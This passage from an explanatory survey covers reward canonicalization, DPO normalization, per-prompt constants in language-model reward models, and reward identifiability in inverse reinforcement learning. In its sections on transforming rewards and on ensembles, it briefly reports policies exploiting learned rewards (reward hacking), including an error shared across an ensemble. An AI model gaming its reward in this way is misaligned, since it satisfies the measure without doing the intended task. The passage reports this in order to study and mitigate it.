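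*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested other explanations by giving each of 124 people saliency maps, bars that break an agent's predicted reward into types, both, or neither. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compared a broad range of techniques for describing rewards. A similar experiment could show people a learned reward before and after preprocessing and ask them to predict behaviour or find a planted error.

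### Use in later work

Recent surveys mention the method. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it among ways to make a reward function readable, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends it for evaluating rewards. Examples of its use are harder to find. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) groups it with decision trees and other readable representations, says that these can hurt performance, and explains rewards with examples instead. That concern is reasonable when a tree replaces a network, but preprocessing a reward to make it readable leaves the original available for training.

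*MAVRL* (2026) learns rewards from several types of human feedback and plots them on 10×10 grids after adjusting only their scale and offset. This is enough if each reward depends only on the agent's current square, because two such rewards that are equivalent in every environment can differ only in scale and offset. If a reward also depends on the next square, differences between the plots could come from shaping.

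Most recent work on reading rewards concerns language models, where a reward model usually gives one score to a complete answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten such models score every possible one-token answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, and compared the rankings. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) takes the difference between two answers' scores and traces it to parts of the network. Comparing answers to the same prompt cancels any part of the score that depends only on the prompt, so neither method needs a separate step to remove it.

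These tools simplify the model's internals instead of the reward values. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trains a reward model whose score depends on a small number of recognizable features. Jenner and Gleave had similarly suggested that sparsity in the features might suit saliency maps better than sparsity in the rewards.

A simple breakdown can still mislead. Nadaf found that the parts of a network that seemed to contribute most to the score were not the ones that mattered most when their activity was swapped between answers. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other.

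## Canonical rewards in language-model preference training

Training leaves the prompt-only part of a reward model's score undetermined. The model learns r(x,y), the score of an answer y to a prompt x, from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

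Adding a constant C(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the difference between any two scores, so every C(x) fits the preference data equally well. Rescaling the scores does change the predictions. For example, doubling a difference from 1 to 2 raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response wins from 73% to 88%.

Adding a constant C(x) to the score of every answer to a prompt x is potential shaping in a one-step problem, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends after the answer. The end state has a potential of zero, so shaping adds γ·0 − Φ(x) = −Φ(x) to the score of every answer to x. Φ can be any function of the prompt, so C(x) can be too.

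### Four ways to fix the constant

Statisticians have the same freedom when they fit the Bradley–Terry model to a finite list of items, such as the players in a tournament. They often require the scores to sum to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does. A prompt has far too many possible answers to sum over, so the rules for language models use a few sampled answers or a reference model π_ref, usually the language model before preference training.

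Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores them 2 and 4.

| Rule | Amount subtracted | New scores | Meaning of a zero score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the reference model's mean score | 2.4 | −0.4, 1.6 | As good as the reference model's average |
| Subtract the score of a reference answer (here the first) | 2 | 0, 2 | As good as that answer |
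| Penalize non-zero mean scores in training | 3 | −1, 1 | Halfway between the compared answers |
| Direct Preference Optimization, β = 1 | 2.82 | −0.82, 1.18 | Preference training leaves the answer's probability unchanged |

The mean rule is VAL with π_ref as the fixed policy, so the new score is an advantage. The penalty comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which adds a small multiple of (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))² to the training loss, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. If a prompt has only one pair, the preference data depend only on the difference between the two scores and the penalty depends only on their sum, so the sum can go to zero without affecting the difference. If people compare all pairs among three answers, the three sums can all be zero only if every score is zero, so the penalty also shrinks the differences slightly.

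### The normalization behind Direct Preference Optimization

Preference training usually maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a single prompt, the objective is

E[r(x,y)] − β·E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π

The second expectation is the KL divergence from π to π_ref, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

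Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β·log Z(x) − β·E[log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x))]

The last expectation is the KL divergence from π to π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are equal, so π* is the best policy.

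Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β) and doesn't change π*. If the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, exactly one reward in the class therefore has Z(x) = 1, and we reach it by subtracting β·log Z(x). What remains is

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

In the example with β = 1, Z = 0.8e² + 0.2e⁴ = 16.83, so log Z = 2.82. The canonical scores are −0.82 and 1.18, and the best policy gives the two answers with probabilities 0.351 and 0.649. Raising the original scores from 2 and 4 to 7 and 9 would increase log Z to 7.82 but leave the canonical scores and the best policy unchanged.

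Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), used this form to train a language model without a separate reward model. They replaced r in the Bradley–Terry formula with β·log(π/π_ref) and fit π directly to people's choices. This loses no generality, because every class contains a reward of this form. In a test on forum posts judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training on human preferences.

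Unlike VAL, the DPO rule isn't linear. Doubling the original scores to 4 and 8 gives −2.46 and 1.54, which is not twice −0.82 and 1.18. As β grows, the amount subtracted approaches the reference model's mean score of 2.4, and as β shrinks toward 0, it approaches the highest score, 4. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the rule gives the log-probabilities that *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses as a reward, apart from a constant.

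### Shaping token by token

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a step. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and there is no discounting. Over a complete answer, shaping with a potential Φ changes the total reward by −Φ(x), which is again a constant for the prompt x. Comparisons of complete answers therefore cannot determine the potential of an unfinished one, so the class of equivalent rewards has a free number for every unfinished answer.

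DPO fixes all these numbers at once. Its reward for a token a after the text s is

β·log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V*(s') − V*(s)

where V* is the best achievable value, including the KL penalty. The right-hand side is the original reward plus shaping with V* as the potential. Because π*'s probabilities for the next token sum to 1, the DPO normalization holds after every piece of unfinished text, with tokens in place of answers.

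Suppose each answer in the example has two tokens, and the first token determines the second. A reward model scores only complete answers, so the first token gets a reward of 0 and the second gets 2 or 4. V* is 2.82 at the prompt and 2 or 4 after the first token, so DPO's reward is −0.82 or 1.18 for the first token and 0 for the second. Shaping has moved the reward from the end of the answer to the first token, which determines the answer.

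Rafailov and colleagues looked for this effect in a model trained on preferences between whole summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job to a management position. The token rewards picked out both errors and hardly changed elsewhere. This is encouraging, but a hand-picked example doesn't measure how often the rewards locate errors.

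Shaping can affect comparisons of unfinished answers, since the potentials at the two stopping points can differ. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge a partial answer by how they expect it to continue. A person may prefer a promising first step to a poor one even if neither has earned any reward yet. Such choices contain information about the potential, but it is mixed with the person's guess about the continuation.

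### Transforming and combining rewards

The constant does not affect which answer to a prompt scores highest, or which policy is best under the KL penalty. It matters when someone applies a nonlinear function to the scores. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) train on log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a good-enough reference answer. This function flattens out above r_ref, so raising a good answer's score further adds little reward.

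Without a reference score, the strength of this training signal would depend on the arbitrary constant. For scores of 2 and 4, log σ(r) differs by 0.109 between the two answers. For the equivalent scores 7 and 9, it differs by 0.0008. Subtracting the first answer's score from both scores makes the difference 0.566 in either case.

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. If the two judgements are independent, the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good in both respects. Suppose one answer beats the harmlessness and helpfulness references with probability 0.9 each, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformed sum is higher for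 the first answer, which is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small language model on σ(r − r_ref) instead, which is the predicted probability that a person prefers the new answer to the reference. Such functions consistently did better with a reference score than without one. After one pass through the data, their model beat the starting model in 70.8% of length-controlled comparisons. A model trained on the raw reward, which it had learned to exploit, won only 0.1%. However, rescaling scores by their running minimum and maximum, with no reference answer, reached 67.0%. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from shrinking the reward relative to the KL penalty. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c.

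Ensembles, which combine several reward models to reduce the influence of any one model's errors, have a similar problem. Eisenstein and colleagues note that taking the median or minimum score is meaningless if each model has its own constant. Suppose one model scores two answers 2 and 4, and another scores them 3 and 2. The minimums are 2 and 2, a tie. If we add 5 to the second model's scores, the minimums are 2 and 4, both from the first model, and the second answer wins. If we subtract 5 instead, the minimums are −2 and −3, both from the second model, and the first answer wins.

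Averaging avoids this, because the constants add up to another constant. Eisenstein and colleagues found that, with their penalty in place, ensembles were harder to exploit than single models. But all the models in an ensemble sometimes shared an error, and training exploited it.

The scale can still cause trouble when rewards are averaged. *PoEM* (2026) standardizes the scores of several reward models before mixing them in proportions such as 0.85 to 0.15. If the standard deviation is computed over answers to many prompts, it includes differences between prompts, so the constant for each prompt affects each model's weight. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) estimate that differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the score variance across six reward models on one dataset. After standardization, scores for answers to the same prompt would typically differ by about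 35% more in the model at 34% than in the model at 64%, giving the first model more influence than the mixing proportions suggest.

Standardizing separately for each prompt would prevent this. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does so for coding agents. The model compares its own attempts at a task in pairs, which gives each attempt a Bradley–Terry score. The method then standardizes these scores among attempts with the same outcome, because scores from different tasks have no common scale. However, this gives a group of nearly equal attempts the same spread of scores as a group with large differences.

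### Comparing answers to different prompts

Engineers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping the best 30% of answers from a large collection. The constants then determine which prompts the selected answers come from. Although these constants are arbitrary in principle, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that subtracting each prompt's mean reward made the selection worse.

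One experiment used 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A random selection of answers averaged 2.83, and the best possible selection averaged 3.73. Selecting answers by the raw scores of six reward models gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33. Subtracting each prompt's mean score over 12 separately generated answers kept the ranking within every prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33, depending on the model. On a test of whether answers follow precise instructions, the subtraction lowered the pass rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. On a summarization test, five of the six models did worse and one barely changed.

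The raw constants contain useful information, even though the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine them. The likely reason is that one network has to score all prompts. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and averaged the scores. For one of the reward models, a linear function of a numerical summary of the prompt predicted 46% to 59% of the variation in these averages on new prompts. This would not be possible if the constants were arbitrary. The researchers suggest that using a single scale may help a network generalize between prompts, or that low scores for refusals create a common reference point, but they did not test either explanation.

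They used the predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the highest expected score, after allowing for cost. The constants don't affect this choice, because it compares models answering the same prompt.

Raw reward levels are more trustworthy on some datasets than on others. In the 378-prompt set, differences between prompts made up 26% of the variance in human ratings, so some prompts did have better answers. In a successor dataset, human ratings hardly differed between prompts on average, but the reward models' scores still differed a great deal.

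Ratings provide a better basis for a common scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on ratings in three ways, using each prompt's correct mean rating, another prompt's mean, or no mean. With 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on correct means selected answers rated 0.12 higher than the model trained without means. Yet the model without means ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so it would have scored higher on a benchmark that compares only answers to the same prompt, even though it selected lower-rated answers.

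Other proposals collect information that pairwise choices lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) asks whether each answer exceeds two fixed quality thresholds. The probabilities of exceeding them determine the two unknowns in its model of each answer, a mean score and a standard deviation. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) discusses asking people to compare answers to different prompts, which assumes that people have a common scale in mind. *WildReward* (2026) learns from signs of satisfaction in real conversations, using one ordered scale for all of them, and reports more consistent scores across prompts than conventional reward models. In the *Poolwise* test, though, its selection had an average rating of 3.24, no better than those of the other models.

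Shifting each prompt's scores by a constant may not make them comparable across prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between an answer's score and its rank varied by prompt. Answers to different prompts can therefore beat their prompt's average score by the same amount but rank very differently.

### Comparing and interpreting reward models

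Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt can make opposite reward models look alike. Suppose there are two prompts with two answers each. Model 1 scores each pair of answers 0 and 1, and model 2 scores them 1 and 0. If both models add 10 to their scores for the second prompt, the correlation over all four answers is 0.98, although the models disagree on every choice. Subtracting each model's mean score for each prompt changes the correlation to −1. In a one-step problem, this subtraction gives EPIC's canonical form, apart from a constant.

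Eisenstein and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking five answers to the same prompt with each reward model and averaging the rank correlations over prompts. For each task, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds and had almost the same accuracy on held-out preferences. The reward models agreed less as a language model was trained against one of them, especially if they had different pretraining seeds. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change their ranks, so such constants can't explain the disagreements.

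The per-prompt constants can also distort measurements of bias. Lamparth and colleagues show that changing these constants can change the results of a regression of scores on features such as answer length, even though the best policy stays the same. For instance, if a reward model gives higher scores to all answers to prompts that call for long ones, the regression will show a preference for length that has no effect on training. They provide a version of the regression that first centres the data for each prompt.

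A score is hard to interpret without knowing the rule that fixed its zero. Once training has changed the model, DPO's rewards must average below zero over the reference model's answers, because the average equals −β times the KL divergence from π_ref to π. In the two-answer example, the average is −0.42. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the rewards of preferred answers often fall during DPO training. Engineers commonly train the reference model on those same answers first, so their average reward has to drop. The gap between preferred and rejected answers, which expresses the preference, can still widen.

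Fixed cut-offs are unreliable for the same reason. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a raw-score threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of their dataset. In the other half, it kept between 26% and 35%. In the successor dataset, it kept between 46% and 60% for five of the six reward models.

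## What remains ambiguous after shaping and scale are removed

How much of a reward remains after canonicalization depends on which changes the rule treats as harmless. Skalse and colleagues compared reward distances in random environments with 32 states and four actions, so each reward consisted of 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 numbers. A potential has one number per state, so removing shaping leaves 4,064 dimensions. S'-redistribution preserves only the expected reward of each of the 128 state–action pairs, so removing both it and shaping leaves 128 − 32 = 96 dimensions.

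| Dimensions left | 32 states, 4 actions | Two-state world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All rewards | 4,096 | 8 |
| After removing shaping | 4,064 | 6 |
| After removing S'-redistribution too | 96 | 2 |
| After also fixing the scale | 95 | 1 |

EPIC's canonical form therefore keeps 3,968 dimensions that have no effect on any policy's score in a single known environment.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent that maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. Its policy has four probabilities in each of 32 states, and each set of four sums to 1, so the number of independent values an observer can learn is also 32 × 3 = 96. If the observer knows the environment, the discount and the size of the bonus, these values determine the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution. More data from the same environment cannot narrow down the reward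 any further.

### Payments that agree only at even odds

Whether the other 3,968 dimensions matter depends on whether the environment can change. Suppose an action flips a coin and leads to A on heads and B on tails. Three reward functions give (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) for landing in A and B. If the coin is fair, the average reward is 1 under each function. If another action gives a certain reward of 1.1, and we ignore later rewards, an agent should choose it over the coin flip under all three.

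If the coin instead lands on heads nine times in ten, the averages become 1.8, 1 and 0.2. The agent should then flip the coin under the first reward and refuse under the other two. VAL computed at even odds gives all three rewards the same canonical form, which is correct while the odds stay even but discards the information needed to act well once they change.

EPIC distinguishes the three rewards, but this doesn't help if the reward was learned from behaviour at even odds. That behaviour is the same under all three, so the learning algorithm, not the data, determines which one is chosen. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can matter in a new environment, whatever the true reward and training environment are. Whatever expected rewards we choose for the state-action pairs whose next-state probabilities differ between the two environments, some S'-redistribution of the true reward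 has exactly those expected rewards in the new environment.

For the coin, suppose we want an expected reward of −5 when heads has probability 0.9. Rewards of −6.5 for heads and 8.5 for tails average 1 at even odds and −5 at the new odds. If the probability of heads rises only to 0.51, rewards of −299 and 301 give the same two averages. A small change in the odds can therefore greatly lower the expected reward only if the two rewards are very far apart. If no reward exceeds 10 in absolute value, changing the probability of heads by one percentage point moves the average by at most 0.2.

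This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, because there is then no variation across next states to redistribute. However, this assumption must hold for the true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about any restricted set of rewards. A set in which no two rewards differ by shaping can make learning more robust, but only if it contains the true reward and the algorithm always returns a member of it. The outputs of a canonicalization form a set with no two rewards that differ by shaping, but the true reward may lie outside that set even after the learned reward is canonicalized.

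### Rewards that share only their best policies

Many rewards that differ by more than shaping, S'-redistribution and scaling are still equivalent for some kinds of data and some uses. An expert who always acts optimally reveals which actions are best, but not by how much. An engineer who only wants the best policy for one fixed environment needs to know only which actions are best.

In the two-state world, VAL computed with the "never move" policy turns every reward into the form (0, u, v, 0). Rewards that order policies the same way lie on one ray from the origin of the (u, v) plane, while rewards with the same unique optimal policy fill a wedge.

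| Optimal policy | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Switch every step | 2u + v > 0 and u + 2v > 0 |
| Go to B and stay | u > 0 and u + 2v < 0 |
| Go to A and stay | v > 0 and 2u + v < 0 |
| Never move | u < 0 and v < 0 |

More than one policy is optimal on the four borders between wedges, and every policy is optimal at the origin. The plane therefore has infinitely many policy orderings but only nine sets of optimal policies.

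Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether a reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁. There must be a function Ψ of the state such that

E[R₂(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Here Ψ is the optimal value function of R₂. Potential shaping passes this test, and so does any change that makes a bad action worse.

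No linear canonicalization can merge these classes correctly. If a linear rule gives two rewards the same output, adding any multiple of their difference to a reward leaves its output unchanged. The rule would have to give (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) the same output, because switching is optimal for both. Their difference is (0, 1, −1, 0), and adding three times this to the first reward gives (0, 4, −3, 0). The rule would therefore give this reward the same output too, even though its best policy is to go to B and stay.

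A nonlinear rule can do it by giving every optimal action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of −1. This rule passes the test with Ψ = 0 and turns every reward in the switching wedge into (−1, 0, 0, −1). But we have to solve the original task before we can apply the rule, and its output only identifies the best actions. If one of them became unavailable, we couldn't use the output to choose a replacement.

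Even this rule assumes that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time. If an expert may ignore some optimal actions, the zero reward fits any behaviour, since every action is optimal under it. One expert's behaviour can then fit both the zero reward and (0, 1, 0, 0), and another's can fit both the zero reward and (0, −1, 0, 0), but no single expert's behaviour fits both (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0). So "fits the same data" no longer sorts rewards into separate classes from which a canonical form could pick representatives.

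### Places that the data never reach

A transition can be possible without being reachable. In the locked-door world, where both actions in B lead back to B, an agent that starts in B never reaches A. The transitions AA and AB are possible, but no recorded trajectory contains them, so their rewards could be anything.

A linear rule can handle unreachable transitions by setting their rewards to zero. VAL and the minimal canonicalization don't do this by themselves. Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent can reach every state, and suggest deleting any unreachable states beforehand. Deleting them is safe only while the starting states and the dynamics stay the same.

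An optimal expert leaves a harder problem because it may avoid states that are easy to reach. In the ordinary two-state world with the door open, suppose the expert starts in B and never leaves. Then v must be negative and u must be below −2v. The value of u has no lower limit, but if it were too high, the expert would go to A to collect the reward for coming back. The rewards consistent with this behavior are those in the "never move" and "go to B and stay" wedges and on the border between them. The limit on u is an inequality, so a linear rule cannot express it.

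The expert's behaviour does not always determine the reward, even in states the expert reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to fixed-length episodes with continuous states and actions. It finds that behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and changes on state–action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero.

### Comparisons without noise

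People's judgements about pairs of trajectories can contain either more or less information than behaviour. If a person compares short pieces of behaviour without error, and the task ends after one step, the comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards and which are above or below zero, since the person can also compare a step with doing nothing. Skalse and colleagues call a change to the rewards that preserves this information a zero-preserving monotonic transformation.

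Changing rewards while preserving their order can reverse the best choice when outcomes are random. Suppose one option gives a certain reward of 1 and another is a coin flip that gives 0 or 3. The flip is better because it averages 1.5. Taking the square root of every reward preserves the order, but the flip now averages 0.87, so the certain reward is better. A linear rule that assigned both reward functions the same representative would have to ignore the reward for the outcome that originally gave 3, whatever its value, even if it became negative.

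Comparisons of longer pieces of behaviour can reveal more. Suppose there is one state, γ = 0.5, and two actions with rewards of 1 and 1.5. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the same as taking the second action once. If a person judges these equal, their answer determines the ratio between the rewards, and only the scale remains ambiguous. How much noise-free comparisons reveal therefore depends on the environment.

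Noise in people's choices helps identify their reward function if the noise follows a known formula. Under the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section, a person who prefers a certain step to an empty trajectory 73% of the time must assign that step a reward of 1. In principle, enough comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition, including its shaping and scale. But real people's mistakes may not follow the formula, and comparing a step with an empty trajectory is an unnatural task.

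### A lattice of ambiguities

Skalse and colleagues put these cases into one framework. Anything that we can compute from a reward, whether a data source or an application, sorts all rewards into classes that give the same result. A data source f contains enough information for a use g if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The notation f ≤ g means that each class of f lies inside a class of g. This relation orders data sources and uses from least to most ambiguous, though some pairs cannot be compared. This structure is called a lattice.

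| Observed or computed | Changes to the reward that have no effect |
| --- | --- |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of behaviour | Impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Unreachable transitions, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Q-function of a known policy | S'-redistribution |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping and S'-redistribution |
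| Policy ordering | Shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling |
| Set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

(The row on policy ordering comes from the theorem of Skalse and Abate in the first section and assumes that every state is reachable.)

In this framework, a canonicalization c can turn data f into a single answer that is safe for use g only if f ≤ c ≤ g. That is, c must merge all rewards that produce the same data, but no rewards that must stay distinct for g. VAL meets both conditions when the data come from a Boltzmann-rational expert and the use is ordering policies in the same environment. If the use is in an environment with different transition probabilities, no canonicalization can meet both, because some rewards that produce the same data must stay distinct for g.

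Combining data sources can remove such ambiguity. If neither f ≤ g nor g ≤ f holds for two sources f and g, then together they are less ambiguous than either alone. For example, Q-values show only that the coin flip's average reward is 1. A record of the total reward in individual episodes would show whether the flip gives either 2 or 0, or always gives 1.

The right equivalence class can also depend on how much of the reward one is trying to recover. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player whose best response depends on another player's policy. The paper's worst-case error bound for recovering the reward's parameters grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because some actions become extremely rare. Its goal is therefore only to find a reward that produces approximately the same best responses. Even this can be impossible if all the data come from one fixed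 pair of policies.

### Learning from several environments or discounts

Cao and colleagues show what a second environment adds. For an agent with policy π and a randomness bonus of size λ, the link between rewards and log-probabilities from the section on value functions becomes

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S')]

where v is the agent's value function. The policy alone reveals nothing about v. Now suppose we observe a second agent with the same reward but a different environment or discount. Its policy gives another formula for the same r. Setting the two formulas equal gives |S||A| linear equations for the 2|S| unknown values of the two agents.

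If these equations leave only a constant undetermined, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, as they did in the two-state world with the door open and then locked.

A second discount rate is also enough in the two-state world. Suppose a change to the reward is a shaping term for both discounts, with potential Φ under γ₁ and Ψ under γ₂. Let d = Φ(A) − Φ(B) and e = Ψ(A) − Ψ(B). Comparing the terms for AA and AB gives γ₁d = γ₂e, and comparing AA and BB gives (1 − γ₁)d = (1 − γ₂)e. Adding the two equations gives d = e, so d must be zero if the discounts differ. Both potentials are then constant, and so is the change to the reward.

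Cao and colleagues warn that these equations may be sensitive to errors. If the two agents have discounts of 0.90 and 0.91, the difference between their equations contains the potential multiplied by only 0.01, so solving for the potential can magnify errors in the estimated policies about a hundredfold. The answers are more reliable when the environments differ more. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives conditions for two and three environments, and a condition for one environment with two discounts.

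Optimal experts reveal less about their rewards than randomizing ones, but an experimenter can make up for this by choosing the environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies an experimenter who picks a series of environments and sees an optimal policy in each. A single choice between a gamble and a certain reward shows only which is better, but the experimenter can vary the odds until the expert's choice changes, and so find the point at which the two options are equally good. According to Cao and colleagues, if the reward depends only on the state, suitably chosen environments determine it up to scale and a constant.

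A deadline can replace a second environment. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) on agents that act for a fixed number of steps with a reward that doesn't change over time. Suppose an agent in the two-state world starts in A and acts twice. Its last choice depends only on immediate rewards, which reveals AB − AA and BB − BA. Its first choice also depends on the value of being in A or B for the last step. Subtracting AB − AA leaves the difference between those two values, which fixes the reward up to a constant.

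This fails if the environment always cycles through groups of states in the same order. In the three-state cycle from the section on DARD, we can add c to the reward for leaving state 1 and subtract c/γ from the reward for leaving state 2. The changes cancel, so we can't detect them with any deadline.

One environment can also suffice if the reward depends only on the current state. In the two-state world, such a reward has u = −v, and behaviour reveals the difference between the two states' rewards. The assumption can sometimes be tested. For example, the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) has u = 1 and v = 0, and no state-only reward produces the same randomized policy. Cao and colleagues show more generally that a deterministic environment identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state,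 or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

A new task may not require the reward to be fully identified. The 2026 review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that observing experts in environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees transfer even when part of the reward stays unknown. The unknown part does no harm if it has no effect in the new environment either.

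### Using the wrong discount

The effect that makes a second discount informative causes errors when nobody notices that the discount has changed. Suppose a reward contains shaping with discount γ₁ and someone computes EPIC's canonical form with γ₂. We can split the shaping term into

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s')

EPIC removes the part in brackets. The rest depends only on the next state, and for such rewards EPIC just subtracts the mean. The canonical form therefore keeps

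(γ₁ − γ₂)(Φ(s') − E[Φ(S)])

The running example's reward (0, 2, −2, −1) was shaped with γ = 0.5. With γ₂ = 0.75 and uniform distributions, its EPIC distance from (0, 1, 0, 0) is 0.43 instead of 0. In tasks with long horizons, a small mismatch between discount factors can leave a large residue. If potentials are 100 times as large as a typical reward, using a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 leaves a residue about four times that reward.

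If the agent will use a discount of 0.75, the positive distance is correct, because the two rewards no longer order policies the same way and can even have different best policies. For example, shaping (0, 1, 0, 0) at γ = 0.5 with a potential of 6 in B and 0 in A gives (0, 4, −6, −3). At γ = 0.75, the best policy for the second reward is to go to A and stay there, which gives the lowest possible return under the first.

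Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that a slightly wrong discount need not lead to a similar policy ordering. Their earlier 2023 paper had presumed that it would. If shaping doesn't affect a model of behaviour, that model is not robust to any error in the discount, however small, as long as actions make some difference. In the two-state world, reversing the best policy requires a potential in B above 1/(γ₂ − γ₁), which is 4 for discounts of 0.5 and 0.75 but 100 for 0.5 and 0.51. The presumption is therefore reasonable when the potentials are known to be modest, but behaviour alone cannot show that they are.

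### Episodes that end

In a task that ends, shaping is harmless only if the potential is zero in every terminal state. EPIC does not impose this condition.

Suppose that arriving in B ends the episode, that each step of waiting in A gives a reward of −1, and that going to B gives −1.8. With γ = 0.5, waiting forever gives a return of −2, so the agent should go to B. EPIC with uniform D_S turns the reward (−1, −1.8, 0, 0) into (0.05, −0.05, −0.35, 0.35). An agent trained on this canonical reward would wait forever, because waiting now gives 0.05 per step and going to B gives −0.05. The canonical reward offsets this with 0.35 for each later step in B, but the agent never collects it because the episode has ended.

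One remedy is to let the episode continue in B and give the canonical reward there. Another is to use VAL, which takes a policy's value as its potential. Skalse and colleagues define a terminal state as one that leads only to itself with zero reward, so every policy has value zero there and VAL meets the condition automatically.

### The limit set by models of people

So far we have assumed that the model connecting a person's reward to their behaviour is correct. If it may be wrong, very different rewards can explain the same data. Suppose someone in the two-state world always switches. They may plan well and have the reward (0, 1, 0, 0), or they may have the opposite reward, (0, −1, 0, 0), and reliably do the worst thing possible. They may also switch from habit, in which case their reward could be anything.

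*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. Behaviour results from a reward and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner minimize instead of maximize, the behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly any longer.

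A canonical form can't determine which of these explanations is correct, because its only input is a reward. Given (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0), VAL returns two opposite rewards at the maximum distance from each other. They should be kept apart, since training on one when the other is true would be disastrous. The rewards belong to different classes, and we don't know which class is the right one.

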